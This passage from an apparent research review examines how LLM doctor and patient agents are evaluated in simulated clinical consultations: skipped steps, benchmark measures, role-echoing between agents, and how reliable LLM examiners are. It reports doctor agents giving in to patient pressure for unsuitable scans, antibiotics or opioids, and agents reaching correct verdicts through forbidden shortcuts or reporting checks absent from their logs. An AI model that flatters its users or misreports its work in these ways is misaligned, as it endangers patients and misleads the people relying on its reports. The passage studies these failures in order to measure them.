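| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.4 | 62.9 | 55.4 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.6 | 63.1 | 54.8 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7 | 60.6 | 52.9 | 27.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 51.5 | 55.6 | 51.0 | 27.5 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 40.0 | 47.9 | 37.2 | 17.1 |
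| MedGemma | 39.5 | 44.6 | 39.1 | 19.0 |

All seven models date from April 2026 or earlier, so the scores may understate what current models can do. The two lowest-scoring models are the only ones specialized for medicine.

Every item counts equally, so GPT-5.5's score does not mean that 40% of its care was dangerous. In one stroke case, it quickly assessed the patient and correctly decided to give a clot-dissolving drug, but it missed two items. Its first dose of a blood-pressure drug was 20 mg instead of 10 mg, and it did not document a discussion of risks and benefits before the clot-dissolving treatment. In a case about nutrition in pregnancy, it took a detailed dietary history but never stated the recommended fish intake and did not answer the patient's last two questions.

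A doctor agent that stops too early can skip several steps at once. Liang and colleagues also tested a team of five GPT-5.5 agents with different specialties, which decided by majority vote. In the case of a 2-year-old in intensive care, three agents voted to finish because they considered the child stable. The emergency and critical-care agents objected that basic resuscitation had not happened. The vote ended the case before the child had received fluids, a glucose test or naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. Across 100 cases that clinicians had checked, the team averaged 68.0% and a single GPT-5.5 agent 67.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

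### Comparing tests with hospital records

Researchers can check for skipped steps against the care a real patient received instead of a teacher's checklist. In *CP-Env*, the tested model plays each staff member the patient meets. A triage nurse chooses a department, and a specialist then takes a history and orders tests. After the results arrive, the specialist makes a diagnosis or orders more tests.

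Inquiry sufficiency is the share of essential information that the doctor agent asked for. GPT-5 scored 85.28%, and the other eight models scored between 44.50% and 72.37%. But under the printed prompt, the marker writes the list of essential questions and checks the conversation against it in the same step, so it may judge two doctor agents with the same case against different lists. The marker also knows the diagnosis, so it may favour questions that seem important only in hindsight.

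A second measure, investigation coverage, divides the number of tests in both the doctor agent's orders and the hospital record by the number in either. Suppose the appendicitis patient's real doctors ordered a blood count and an ultrasound. A doctor agent that orders both, plus two unnecessary tests, scores 2/4, or 50%. A doctor agent that orders only the ultrasound scores 1/2, also 50%, so the score cannot distinguish excessive testing from a skipped test.

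GPT-5 scored only 3.13% on this measure, although it scored best on inquiry and was the most likely to list the correct diagnosis among its first three (44.81% of cases). *CP-Env* attributes the low coverage to excessive testing. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because if GPT-5 had ordered every recorded test, it would have needed to order about 32 tests for each recorded one to score this low. It may have skipped some recorded tests, or the marker may have failed to match their names.

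Hou and colleagues instead measure recall in ClinicalMC, which follows hospital patients from admission to discharge. Recall is the share of recorded tests that the doctor agent recommends, so recommending extra tests does not lower it. On the English data, GPT-4o-mini recommended only 17.74% of the recorded tests at admission, yet its final diagnoses scored 93.13% on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect diagnoses.

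These two figures come from a static setting, in which the model receives the correct answers to all earlier tasks. When GPT-4o-mini made the final diagnosis, it had the results of tests it had failed to recommend, along with a record of the patient's later assessments and treatment. The figures are therefore not evidence that it could diagnose patients without the tests.

Hou and colleagues also ran a dynamic setting, with about 100 cases in each language, in which a model's own answers carry forward. They tested GPT-4o-mini in this setting only on the Chinese data. It recommended 50.97% of recorded tests, compared with 20.65% in the static setting, but its score for final diagnosis fell from 28.28% to 16.03%. On the English data, Qwen-turbo's score for final diagnosis fell from 89.96% in the static setting to 27.67% in the dynamic one, while its test recall barely changed.

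This fall doesn't measure the harm from skipped tests either, because an error in any task invalidates all later tasks in that case. It is also unclear how invalid tasks were counted in the averages. Qwen-turbo sent 56% of English patients to the right department, but scored 74% on the later task of justifying its first diagnosis. If invalid tasks had counted as zero, that score could not have exceeded 56%.

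### Correct verdicts from prohibited shortcuts

Chatrath and colleagues test whether an agent reached a correct answer in an acceptable way. Their benchmark has no patient agent. The tested agent searches a past hospital record to answer a question, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It must answer yes or no, or report that data are missing or that the evidence is medically ambiguous. The benchmark has 25 types of question with 30 cases each.

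For each type of question, clinicians listed four to nine required steps and three to eight forbidden acts. One forbidden act is treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. The marker compares the agent's report with a log of its searches and gives no credit for any reported check that is not in the log.

The 16 systems tested gave the correct verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. Counting only verdicts reached without a forbidden act lowered the scores by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. GPT-5.5's score fell from 76.1% to 71.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 72.7% to 57.9%, so about one in five of Gemini's correct verdicts involved a forbidden act.

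In one case, a patient with cirrhosis became confused, and the agent had to decide whether the record established the cause. The patient had fluid in the abdomen, which can become infected and cause confusion, but the hospital never took a sample. The correct verdict was therefore that data were missing. Thirteen systems gave a definite answer anyway, and seven of these answered that infection of the fluid had been ruled out. Those seven relied on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray, none of which tests the fluid (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026).

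The same case exposes a gap in the stricter accuracy measure, which penalises forbidden acts but not skipped steps. Three systems gave the correct verdict without completing any of the required steps. They committed no forbidden act, so the measure counts their verdicts as free of defects. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only system to point out that the hospital should have investigated the fluid, but it gave the wrong verdict.

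### Finding out why a step is missing

Even a perfect checklist only shows that a step is missing. Suppose the doctor agent prescribes piperacillin, a type of penicillin, to the appendicitis patient. It should have chosen another antibiotic, and there are three likely reasons why it didn't:

- **It never received the fact.** It asked about allergies, but the patient agent wrongly answered "None."
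- **It lacked the knowledge.** The patient agent reported the allergy, but the doctor agent did not know that piperacillin is a penicillin.
- **It ignored an instruction.** It knew about the allergy, and its prompt told it not to give piperacillin to such patients.

If the doctor agent never asked about allergies, the missing question is the earlier error and needs its own explanation.

The transcript and case record are enough to identify a missing fact. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026) gives an example in which the patient's mother had a heart attack at 56, but when the doctor asks about heart disease in the family, the simulated patient replies, "No heart issues." A doctor agent that then failed to consider inherited risk would not be at fault.

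A sample consultation in *CP-Env* contains a similar error. The hospital record lists four completed scans, but when the specialist asks for the reports, the patient agent denies having had any scans. The doctor agent could still get the results because it had a tool for retrieving them. Otherwise, it might have ordered the same scans again or made a diagnosis without the results.

To separate the other causes, researchers can run the case again with one thing changed.

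| Change | If the doctor agent now avoids piperacillin | If it still prescribes piperacillin |
|---|---|---|
| A scripted patient always reports the allergy when asked | The patient agent's answer was probably the cause | The cause probably lies with the doctor agent |
| The patient is scripted, and the prompt also states that piperacillin is a penicillin and must not go to this patient | The doctor agent lacked the knowledge or failed to apply it | The doctor agent is not following the instruction |

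The second change supplies knowledge but also acts as a reminder, so it cannot show whether the doctor agent did not know the rule or forgot to use it. Asking the model outside the consultation whether piperacillin is safe for someone with a penicillin allergy helps to distinguish these cases. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* takes a related approach by rewriting a mistake so that it can be tested in a single prompt. If the mistake recurs there, a long conversation is not needed to explain it.

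One rerun is not enough, because a language model may behave differently each time. Suppose the doctor agent prescribes piperacillin in 12 of 20 ordinary runs, 11 of 20 with a scripted patient, and 1 of 20 when the prompt also states the rule. The patient agent is then unlikely to be the main cause. It is more likely that the doctor agent didn't know the rule or didn't use it.

Scripting has drawbacks too. A script must match the many ways doctor agents can word the same question. *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (2026) reduces this problem by having the doctor agent write answer options with each question for the patient agent to choose from. The fixed lookup in *MedEvoEval* does not match alternative names for tests, so a doctor agent could order the right test under another name and receive no result.

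MedSP1000's scores combine all these causes. Twelve clinicians reviewed 100 of its runs, and 97.7% of their ratings for the quality of the simulation and marking were 4 or 5 out of 5, so faulty patient agents are unlikely to explain most of the missed items. But the doctor agents never saw the checklist, and Liang and colleagues suggest that they scored low on learning from errors because those items require self-reflection that nobody asked for. Rerunning the cases with those items in the prompt would test this.

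### When the patient presses for unsuitable care

*SycoEval-EM* comes closer to isolating cases where the doctor ignores instructions, because every doctor agent has the relevant guideline in its prompt. The patient agent demands a CT scan for a migraine-type headache, antibiotics for sinusitis that is probably viral, or opioids for recent back pain. It keeps pressing through ten exchanges, using one of five tactics, such as expressing fear or citing supposed studies. The study ran 75 consultations with each of 19 models, 1,425 in total.

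The share of consultations in which the doctor agent gave in ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini to 100% for Mistral Medium 3.1. The average varied little with the tactic, from 35.1% to 39.3%, and more with the request. Doctor agents gave in to 44.0% of demands for a scan, 37.9% for antibiotics and 27.2% for opioids. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids or antibiotics but agreed to 52.0% of the scans, so a single overall rate would obscure its weakness on scans.

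In one consultation, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cited the evidence against a scan, then ordered one by the third exchange. Lack of knowledge cannot explain this, but the doctor agent's prompt also told it to be helpful and empathetic, so it may have put one instruction ahead of another.

The study had no neutral patient or version without the guideline for comparison, so it does not show how much of this behaviour the pressure caused or what effect the guideline had. A patient agent that argues for ten exchanges could also invent a new warning sign, such as sudden weakness in one arm, that could make ordering a scan the right decision. Attributing a particular failure to the doctor agent therefore still requires checking what the patient agent told it.

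### Is recorded care a fair standard?

*CP-Env*'s coverage measure and ClinicalMC's recall both treat the tests that real doctors ordered as the right ones. But doctors also order tests that patients don't need. *SycoEval-EM* cites an estimate that low-value care accounts for 10% to 30% of health spending. A doctor agent therefore loses marks when it skips an unnecessary test that the real doctor ordered, even though skipping it is better care.

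Doctors also leave out tests that patients need. In the cirrhosis case, the hospital never sampled the abdominal fluid. A doctor agent that ordered this test would lower its coverage score in *CP-Env*, because the test is not in the record.

Still, a medical student who answered 100 sampled cases for Hou and colleagues recommended 86.39% of the tests in the hospital records at admission on the English data. Unusual decisions by the original doctors therefore cannot easily explain why GPT-4o-mini recommended only 17.74%, although recall does not measure how many extra tests the student ordered.

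Benchmarks can check the doctor agent against guidelines instead of recorded care. *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* compares each piece of information the doctor agent collects with preset criteria. Chatrath and colleagues label each rule behind their verdicts as coming from a named guideline, established medical knowledge or a choice made for the benchmark, so readers can see which rules are most open to dispute.

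Neither approach fully resolves the objection that experts can skip steps safely. Teachers write checklists partly to make students thorough, but an experienced doctor might recognise appendicitis after a few questions and an examination, and skip the rest because the answers would not change the treatment. Penalising that doctor would mean valuing thoroughness for its own sake.

Most patients are not allergic to penicillin, so a doctor who never asks about the allergy will usually do no harm, but cannot know which patient is the exception. A step should therefore count as critical if a plausible answer could change the treatment, regardless of what happened to this patient. Researchers could also have experienced doctors work through the same simulated cases and remove from the critical steps any that most of them skip, unless the step guards against a rare but serious harm.

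## Agents that take on their partner's role

Sometimes an agent starts playing its partner's role. This differs from oversharing or slipping out of persona, where a patient agent is still playing a patient. Asked whether she has vomited, the appendicitis patient might do the doctor agent's reasoning and reply, "That would fit your symptoms, so we should check your white cell count." A doctor agent might make up its own evidence by asking where the pain is now and adding "It has moved to the lower right" before the patient can answer.

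### Role-flipping in early simulations

Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, looked for such swaps in CAMEL AI-Society, a collection of conversations between pairs of agents. One agent, the "user", gives instructions for a task, and the other, the "assistant", carries them out. The user had to label its messages "Instruction" and the assistant had to use "Solution", which made swaps easy to detect. The study counted a message with the partner's label as a role flip and a message with neither label as an interruption. Interruptions were often stray apologies or empty praise.

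Flips occurred in 2.94% of conversations, rarely in the first six messages. Conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for the whole collection. Interruptions also seem to make flips more likely. A flip occurred in 8.22% of conversations with an interruption, which implies a rate of about 1.1% in the rest.

In one conversation, an accountant agent told an actor agent to enter some expenses, and the actor agreed. The accountant then apologised for an error and asked the actor to repeat the last instruction. When the actor did, the accountant treated it as an order to itself and copied the actor's earlier reply almost word for word.

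The true rate may be higher than 2.94%, because the rule misses any agent that takes over its partner's job without using its partner's label.

### The echoing study

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a study from the software company Salesforce, defines the failure without relying on labels. An agent echoes when it abandons its assigned identity and its language or decisions fit its partner's instead. A patient that is merely too agreeable does not meet this definition.

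GPT-4o read the full transcript of each conversation and judged whether either agent had echoed and, if so, which one, and in which message it first did so.

In most of the conversations, a customer agent booked a hotel room, bought a car or ordered industrial supplies from a seller agent. Each agent had its own goals, tools and private scoring rule, and saw only the messages its partner sent. Shekkizhar and colleagues paired 22 versions of the customer agent with three versions of the seller agent, which gave 66 configurations. Together with a medical test, these produced more than 2,500 conversations.

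Echoing rates in the commercial settings ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the type of deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations in all three settings. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply orders. Larger models did not always echo less, since the small Llama 3.1 8B echoed in 11.5% of conversations.

Some agents took on their partner's role completely. When a supplier agent had no details of a battery cell in its catalogue, the buyer agent, running on the reasoning model o3, wrote a formal offer to supply 100,000 of the cells at $3.20 each.

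The usual measure of success, a completed deal, does not detect echoing. The judge examined only the 93.2% of conversations that ended in a deal, so every echo it found came from an apparent success. In one car sale, the seller agent asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The buyer agent replied as if it were the seller, offering to include the camera for a total of $35,000, and the seller agent accepted. The buyer agent got a good price, but this does not show that it can negotiate.

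Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 91.1% of 150 commercial conversations. But when Shekkizhar and colleagues gave four judges the same sample, the share flagged ranged from 28.0% with GPT-4o to 46.2% with GPT-4.1. The large differences between models are therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

### The doctor-patient test

Shekkizhar and colleagues also tested the 66 configurations in a medical check-up scenario, where the agents had no money at stake and no competing goals. Echoing was much rarer, occurring in 2% of conversations with GPT-5, 15% to 18% with the Gemini 2.5 models and 30% with Llama 3.1 8B. It never occurred with the other models.

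In one of these consultations, Gemini 2.5 Flash played a patient with diabetes and high blood pressure. After the doctor agent ordered tests, the patient agent began to interpret its own blood sugar readings. It told the doctor agent that "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like" and explained what the blood pressure test would help assess. The doctor agent thanked it for the details and continued the consultation.

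Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the clear difference in authority and knowledge between doctor and patient helps agents stay in role. They did not test this, and the check-up also differed from the sales in other ways, such as having no deal to close. Llama 3.1 8B does not fit this explanation because it echoed more in the check-up than in the sales. But its 30% result is imprecise. With the minimum of ten runs per configuration, it would represent 9 of 30 conversations, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

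They also warn that echoing is harder to recognise in medicine, because patients and doctors legitimately share medical reasoning. Someone who has had diabetes for years may well know that a reading is high, and could reasonably say, "My sugar has been high, so I wondered about my diabetes." In the Gemini example, the words "your diabetes" and "we" show the swap more clearly than the medical content does. The human reviewers checked only commercial conversations, so nobody knows how well the judge made this distinction.

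### Onset, reasoning and prompts

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, near the end of conversations that lasted only about nine turns. Shekkizhar and colleagues take this as a sign that agents lose track of their instructions as the conversation grows. The closing stage of a sale may matter as much as the length of the conversation, because in several of the printed examples the customer agent switches roles while confirming a purchase, which is normally the seller's job. A consultation has a similar stage, when the doctor sums up the plan and the patient agent might repeat it back as if giving the advice.

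Reasoning before each reply helped only a little. Models took on their partner's role in 37.7% of conversations without reasoning and in about 32.8% with it, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. In their written reasoning, the models rarely checked which role they were playing.

Clearer prompts had a modest effect. The strictest version told the customer agent that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's success. With every version, Gemini 2.5 Flash still took on its partner's role in at least 64% of conversations.

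The most effective remedy was a structured reply with two fields. The agent had to briefly describe its own role in the first and write its message in the second, and the software passed only the message to the partner. This reduced echoing to about 9% with GPT and Claude Sonnet models. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not try it with the Gemini 2.5 models, which echoed most, because those models could not combine the format with their tools. The researchers report results only for the commercial settings.

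Another attempt to keep agents in their roles failed. Every few turns, the software added a reminder of the agent's identity to one of the agent's earlier messages. Agents copied the reminder into their replies, and one customer agent still talked like hotel staff in the text directly above the copied reminder.

### Three explanations for echoing

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a system for generating conversations between agents, propose three causes.

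One possible cause is a mismatch in speaker labels. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of messages labelled "user" or "assistant", and they are trained to write the next assistant message. Suppose a simulation keeps a single transcript in which the patient is the user and the doctor is the assistant. This works for the doctor agent, but the patient agent also has to write the next assistant message. The doctor's questions are therefore labelled as the patient agent's own earlier messages, and it may continue writing as the doctor.

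Training could also cause echoing more directly. Developers train chat models to explain, suggest and reassure, but seldom to play someone who needs help, so a model playing a patient may fall back into the helper's role.

The third cause is feedback. Once a patient agent gives advice, that advice becomes part of the transcript, and the doctor agent may respond as if it were the one being helped. In an example from Luo and Laban, a client agent says it feels overwhelmed by financial planning, then in its next message asks its adviser, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Later the client promises to be there for the adviser, and the adviser thanks it for the support.

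### What relabelling the transcript changes

Luo and Laban tested software that records who wrote each message and gives each agent its own copy of the transcript, with every message labelled as either its own or its partner's. The wording and order stay the same. The simulated clients wanted everyday advice, such as help with legal or emotional problems. The table shows how often human annotators found echoing when the agents shared an ordinary transcript.

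| Model playing the client | Partner: GPT-4o mini | Partner: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Partner: Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With the relabelled transcripts, the annotators found no echoing in any of the nine pairings. This is strong evidence that labels matter, at least in this set-up. The rates with a shared transcript may be unusually high, because the partner was prompted to chat casually as a peer, which made the two roles less distinct than those of doctor and patient.

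Differences between the models must matter as well as labels, because GPT-4o mini echoed far more than Qwen-Plus with the same shared transcript. The echoing study also seems to have labelled its transcripts correctly. Its printed code for the identity reminder treats the "assistant" messages in an agent's history as that agent's own. If all the study's conversations were labelled this way, Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in most of its conversations despite having the right labels.

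Luo and Laban did not test the three causes separately, and they point out that relabelling could also weaken the other two. Researchers could test feedback directly by inserting one scripted slip into an otherwise normal conversation and counting how often the partner follows it.

Their results also show that an automatic judge can be unreliable when echoing is rare. With relabelled transcripts, the judge still flagged 3% to 24% of conversations, depending on the pairing, while the annotators found no echoing. For DeepSeek-V3.2 paired with GPT-4o mini, the judge's rate rose from 4% to 7% after relabelling, while the annotators' rate fell from 12% to zero. The judge was Qwen-max rather than GPT-4o, but the result is still a reason to treat the low rates in the doctor-patient test with caution.

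Relabelling was less effective at keeping the agents' personalities stable. Luo and Laban asked the client agents the same three questions, such as what motivated them at this stage of life, before and during each conversation, and measured how much the meaning of the answers changed. Relabelling reduced the change in eight of nine comparisons but did not eliminate it. An agent can therefore stay in its role while gradually losing its persona.

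### Which agent is more likely to slip?

If training is part of the cause, the agent that needs help should take on its partner's role more often than the agent that gives it. In CAMEL, Das and colleagues found role flips only in the user agent, which was supposed to give instructions but started carrying them out. Customer agents also echoed more than seller agents in the Salesforce study, but this is weaker evidence because the three seller models were chosen partly for their low echoing rates.

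In a consultation, the patient agent is therefore probably more likely to take on its partner's role than the doctor agent, whose role is close to that of an ordinary AI assistant. The reverse failure, in which a doctor agent answers its own questions, is probably less common, but none of these studies measured it separately.

### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have replaced all those tested in the echoing study, and nobody seems to have published a replication with the newer ones, so the study's rates should not be applied to current models.

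Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) report related evidence from a newer but small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*. They had the model reflect on the same conversations from the user's point of view and from the assistant's, and used the average difference between its internal states to measure how strongly it represents the user's role. When the model played the user in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, this measure fell as the conversations went on, with all four types of prompt they tried.

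The assistant's messages in this test came from recorded conversations, so the partner could not react to the model's slips. The user role can therefore apparently fade even without feedback between two agents. However, a weaker signal of the user role does not necessarily mean that the model is echoing its partner. Across other simulations, the signal correlated only moderately (0.43) with how closely the model's messages resembled those of real users.

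*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that an earlier model, Llama 2 70B, also drifted significantly from its given personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. Designers of medical simulations still guard against such drift. In *DischargeBench*, a second model checks every patient message for it.

### Drift in clinical teams

Real care often involves more than two people, and some of their roles are similar. For example, a trainee who starts to speak with the supervising doctor's authority has changed roles but does not sound out of place.

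In *A Self-Evolving LLM Agent Framework for Role-Based Norm Compliance in Healthcare*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of two to four agents, each playing a doctor, nurse, trainee, administrator or patient. They describe three recurring problems: attention drift, in which an agent omits confirmation steps late in the conversation; authority drift, in which an agent goes beyond what its role allows; and poor coordination, in which agents in different roles make conflicting plans.

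Each role had a set of if-then rules, such as escalating a case when warning signs appear. A language model judged whether agents broke the rules. The table gives the violation rates for three of the set-ups.

| Set-up | Medication review | Emergency triage | Discharge planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt only | 50% | 29% | 31% |
| Role prompt with the rules added | 35% | 47% | 31% |
| Full system, which reviews its mistakes and updates its prompt | 27% | 13% | 15% |

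Adding the rules to the prompt helped in the medication review but not in discharge planning. In triage, violations rose and the judge's score for how well the doctor agent kept to its role fell from 0.72 to 0.64. Ruan and colleagues suggest that a long list of rules can overload the model. However, most of the paper's average severity scores are exact ninths, so there were probably only nine simulated cases per set-up, and the increase in triage violations could be due to chance.

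The paper gives no counts for the three problems and does not break the violations down by turn. Some of these agents may have broken their rules from the first message, which would be a failure to adopt the role rather than a drift away from it.

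## Examiners and judges that mark the conversation

Two kinds of rater score a finished conversation. A marking examiner grades the doctor agent's work against a mark scheme. An LLM judge is a language model that labels places in the transcript where an agent broke its role. Either can record something that did not happen or miss something that did. For example, if a marking examiner awards a point for an allergy question the doctor agent never asked, the score is wrong even if every agent in the consultation kept to its role.

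### Three agents and six assessors in Leeds

In *AI-Simulated Clinical Consultations*, Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues (2025) had people assess a patient agent, a doctor agent and a marking examiner in the same conversations. All three ran on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results are not a guide to current models.

The four stations came from a practice OSCE in paediatrics at the University of Leeds. The patient agent played a mother worried that the MMR vaccine causes autism, a father whose baby had meningitis, a father whose child had a harmless heart murmur, and a teenage girl who had harmed herself. The patient and doctor agents held one written conversation per station, and the examiner agent marked it. Three paediatric consultants and three patient volunteers who help to run the OSCE then read all four conversations.

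That gave 24 ratings of the patient agent, and in 15 of them the assessor agreed that it was faithful to its character. The patient volunteers agreed in 9 of their 12 ratings and the consultants in 6 of 12, so even a direct human rating of role adherence depends on who gives it. Assessors found the agent good at expressing emotion but too eager. When asked what had happened, the agent playing the teenage girl told the whole story of her evening in one reply, without a real patient's hesitation. The consultants also found that the agent changed its mind more easily than patients do.

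At first the examiner agent marked very leniently, so Saggar and colleagues told it to be strict. The table shows the overall grades for the doctor agent.

| Marker | MMR vaccine | Meningitis | Self-harm | Heart murmur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | Very good pass | Borderline | Borderline | Clear pass |
| Clinician 2 | Very good pass | Borderline | Clear pass | Clear pass |
| Clinician 3 | Clear pass | Clear fail | Clear fail | Clear pass |
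| Examiner agent | Clear pass | Borderline | Clear fail | Borderline |

The paper still describes the examiner as tending to be lenient, but these grades are fairly strict. The examiner did not grade above the median of the three clinicians' grades in any station, and it gave a borderline grade for the heart murmur when all three clinicians gave a clear pass. The clinicians also disagreed with each other, giving three different grades in the self-harm station, where the doctor agent never asked about drug use or sexual relationships.

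### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree often by luck, especially if both give the same mark to almost everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each assigned marks at random but in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

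Suppose a person and an LLM judge each read 100 consultations for leaks.

| | Judge flags a leak | Judge flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Person finds a leak** | 2 | 3 |
| **Person finds nothing** | 3 | 92 |

The judge and the person each flag 5 of the 100 consultations, and they agree on 94. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%, so kappa is 0.035 / 0.095, or 0.37. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the person on 95 consultations, one more than the real judge, but have a kappa of 0. High raw agreement is therefore almost no evidence that a judge can detect a rare breach.

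In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), two physicians and an LLM judge marked the same 234 answers from a medical model. The judge agreed with each physician on about 82% of answers, with kappas of 0.36 and 0.26, while the physicians agreed with each other on 93.6%, with a kappa of 0.78. The paper attributes the judge's low kappas to the small number of positive cases. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the judge disagreed with each physician almost three times as often as the physicians disagreed with each other.

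A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses when marks are on a scale. Saggar and colleagues used it to compare marks on the stations' individual criteria, such as explaining the risks of the vaccine. Their examiner agent's kappas with the three clinicians were 0.54, 0.36 and 0.26 (mean 0.39). The three pairs of clinicians had kappas of 0.42, 0.22 and 0.35 (mean 0.33). The examiner therefore agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, though agreement was fairly low in both cases. With only about 35 criteria across four conversations, the difference between the means could easily be due to chance.

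*DischargeSim* (2025) tested an LLM judge on 49 simulated hospital discharges. A nurse and a physician each chose the better of two explanations for the patient, with a kappa of 0.715 between them. The judge's kappa with these experts was 0.591, so it agreed with them slightly less than they agreed with each other.

### How accurate are human markers?

Comparing a judge's marks with people's marks assumes that the people are right. *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice* (2002) tested that assumption with hidden recorders. Actors trained as standardized patients visited clinics in California and afterwards completed a checklist of what the doctor had done. A trained reviewer completed the same checklist from a transcript of the recording. Across 40 visits, the two checklists agreed on 91% of the 1,258 items that could be checked by ear, with a kappa of 0.81.

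Judged against the recording, the actors credited 95% of the steps the doctor had taken (sensitivity) and correctly marked 85% of the skipped steps as not done (specificity). About two thirds of all disagreements with the recording were credits for steps the doctor had skipped.

The actors had instructions to give the doctor the benefit of the doubt, which probably explains much of this. The error is still large for anyone interested in skipped steps, because a marker like this would miss about one in seven omitted allergy questions. An examiner that marks from a complete transcript has an advantage over these actors, who had to remember the visit.

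Examiners also differ in how strict they are. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared marks from DeepSeek-V3 with marks from teachers at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. Ninety-two medical students each spoke with one simulated patient for up to 15 minutes, and one of ten teachers marked each interview without seeing the AI's marks. Information gathering was worth 50 of the 100 points and was marked on a checklist of about 40 items. Communication was worth the other 50 and was marked on ten broader criteria.

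The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measured agreement between raters by comparing their disagreement with the real differences between students. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| | Total | Information | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between AI and teacher (ICC) | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Share of unexplained variation in teachers' marks due to who marked | 37% | 23% | 52% |

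Agreement was better on the checklist than on communication, where the teachers' own standards also varied most. This is a reason to use examiners that check for specific steps rather than ones that judge bedside manner.

The ICC is low partly because nearly all the students were good. Half of the teachers' totals fell between 91 and 95, and it is hard to agree on small differences. Gao and colleagues estimate that the ICC would be about 0.72 in a more varied group. For a single student, though, the teacher's mark could be about 5 points below the AI's or 7 points above it, a larger gap than that between most students in this group. Only one teacher marked each student, so the study cannot show whether two teachers would have agreed any better.

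Gao and colleagues' figures appear to show that the AI was relatively harsh on weaker students, although they conclude that it was relatively generous to them. They subtract the AI's mark from the teacher's, and this difference shrinks as marks rise. The AI's lowest total was 77, while the teachers' lowest was 84.

### Item marks and section totals

Rueda, Al-Shamali and colleagues used both kinds of rater in *Enhancing Psychiatry Training Using an Agentic AI Simulated Consultation Tool*, which describes a system for Canadian psychiatry residents. In the first test, a psychiatrist agent interviewed the patient agent in 227 invented cases of depression, and automatic judges scored the transcripts. The patient agent averaged 0.99 out of 1 for role adherence. It averaged 0.42 for professionalism, but that criterion does not suit the role. A depressed patient has no reason to sound professional,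 so a low score may be a sign of good acting.

When people then used the system, the patient agent expressed 105 of 110 listed symptoms and 51 of 56 listed behaviours. These counts confirm that the agent portrayed the cases, but they don't confirm the 0.99 figure because they don't measure oversharing.

After each interview, the user presented the case to an examiner running on GPT-4.1. The examiner and two psychiatrists each completed the 98-item form that Canada uses to assess its residents. On single items, the examiner's intraclass correlation (ICC) with the psychiatrists ranged from 0.25 to 0.49. The psychiatrists agreed less with each other, with ICCs of 0.25 for research staff who played residents and 0.19 for real residents.

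When Rueda and colleagues added the items into five section totals, agreement on the real residents rose to an ICC of between 0.89 and 0.93. Some of this improvement is genuine, because random errors on single items partly cancel in a total. But 98 items cannot divide equally into five sections, and a longer section tends to have a higher total whoever marks it, which raises the ICC even if the markers do not agree about the residents. The printed statistics imply 45 section totals, which fits nine residents, but the paper reports eight. The ninth had exchanged little more than greetings and received zero from the examiner, and including that session would have raised the agreement further.

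Individual items matter most for role adherence, because two raters can give a doctor agent the same total score while disagreeing about whether it asked about allergies.

### Raters tested on simulated learners

If human marks are unreliable, researchers can test an AI examiner on performances whose quality they set themselves. Gin, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *"Crash Test Dummies" for AI-Enabled Clinical Assessment*, created 40 simulated medical students with known levels of ability in six areas, such as patient care and professionalism. Each student saw four simulated patients, and four AI raters marked every conversation.

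Gin and colleagues' statistical model separates two faults that a simple agreement score mixes together. A rater may be too strict or too lenient, or may be unable to tell good work from bad. In the model, the rater forms an impression of each piece of work:

**Impression = d × true quality + random error**

The rater then awards a higher mark for each threshold the impression passes. The positions of the thresholds determine the rater's severity, and d measures detection. Higher thresholds make a rater stricter, but researchers can correct for that strictness afterwards. If d is close to zero, the marks are mostly noise, and no adjustment can fix them.

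The estimated abilities correlated with the true ones in all six areas, from 0.76 for patient care to 0.38 for learning from one's own practice. The raters' severity varied between areas much more than their detection did. All four raters used the same model and prompt with different random seeds, so their similarity shows little about how another model would mark.

Some abilities did not carry over from one case to the next. For medical knowledge, the average correlation between cases was 0.03, so a student who appeared knowledgeable with one patient was hardly more likely to appear so with another. The cases may have given the students too few chances to show what they knew. Gin and colleagues leave an item out, instead of marking it as a failure, when the patient agent never creates an opportunity to show that skill. A checklist for doctor agents needs the same rule.

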